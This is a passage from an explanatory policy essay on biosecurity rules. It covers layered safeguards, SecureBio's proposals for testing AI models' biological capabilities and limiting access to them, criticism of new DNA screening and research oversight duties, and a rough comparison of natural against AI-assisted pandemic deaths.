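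The timing of any one rule matters less when a government has several layers of safeguards. If nine unrelated safeguards each stopped only 30% of attempts, about 4% would get past all nine. If one of them wasn't ready in time, about 6% would get past the other eight. The benefit shrinks if the same trick defeats several safeguards at once.

SecureBio's proposals focus on AI models. It wants the federal government to require independent biology tests for any model the government buys or uses. Developers that submit their models to testing and deal with the risks would get some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio also wants standard tests, so that results can be compared across models and over time, and a national rule that blocks unverified users from models' advanced biological abilities by default.

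The first proposal could take effect soon, because a government can set conditions on its own purchases more easily than it can regulate a whole industry. The rule on access would restrict many more people, so it needs stronger evidence or a trigger. SecureBio acknowledges that governments would still have to decide who can declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what should happen next.

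### Objections to acting early

Researchers already face a lot of new paperwork. Under the July policy on high-risk research, institutions must evaluate all their proposed and current life sciences projects. Mondaq lists other duties, including annual training, a new review structure and monitoring of some research without federal funding. The screening policy adds to this. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article for a Chinese science newspaper, reports the reactions of several American specialists. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but expected a huge amount of extra work for biosafety officers. Drew Endy of Stanford University called it real progress but doubted whether NIST would get the money for everything it has to do in a short time.

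Some of this harm to research is avoidable. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and DNA to stay cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers. Measuring the last goal as carefully as the others would show whether a rule was harming research more than expected.

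A rule can also take effect before anyone knows how to check that people are following it properly. Mehta and Hopkins warn that without reliable ways to measure screening, a legal duty to screen could become a compliance exercise with little effect on security. They add that strict rules can favour large suppliers, which can afford the staff to comply. They still support compulsory screening, but think testing methods and a market for screening services should be in place before the government requires suppliers to use outside screeners. This is a good reason to start work on the methods now, but a weaker reason to postpone all rules.

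Other critics worry about neglecting more likely threats. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told reporters, whose account 王 relays, that screening is necessary but is only one of many tools. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness for any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

A rough calculation supports her. According to Guerra, COVID-19 killed about 7 million people by the confirmed count, and the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50 to 100 million. There have been at least two natural pandemics on that scale in a little over a century, which suggests a yearly chance of about 2%. If each killed 7 million people, the average would be 140,000 deaths a year. Righetti's scenario, in which AI helps attackers and nobody adds safeguards, has a yearly chance of about 1%. His figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, for an average of 14,000 a year. On these numbers,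 natural pandemics kill about ten times as many people a year on average.

Two pandemics are a very small sample, and Righetti's range is wide. How much each pound or dollar would reduce the danger also matters, and checking DNA orders probably costs far less than developing vaccines. But officials have limited attention, and after the 2001 attacks the American government neglected natural disasters while it prepared for terrorism. Britain's £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures avoids that mistake, since it should help against an outbreak whatever its cause.
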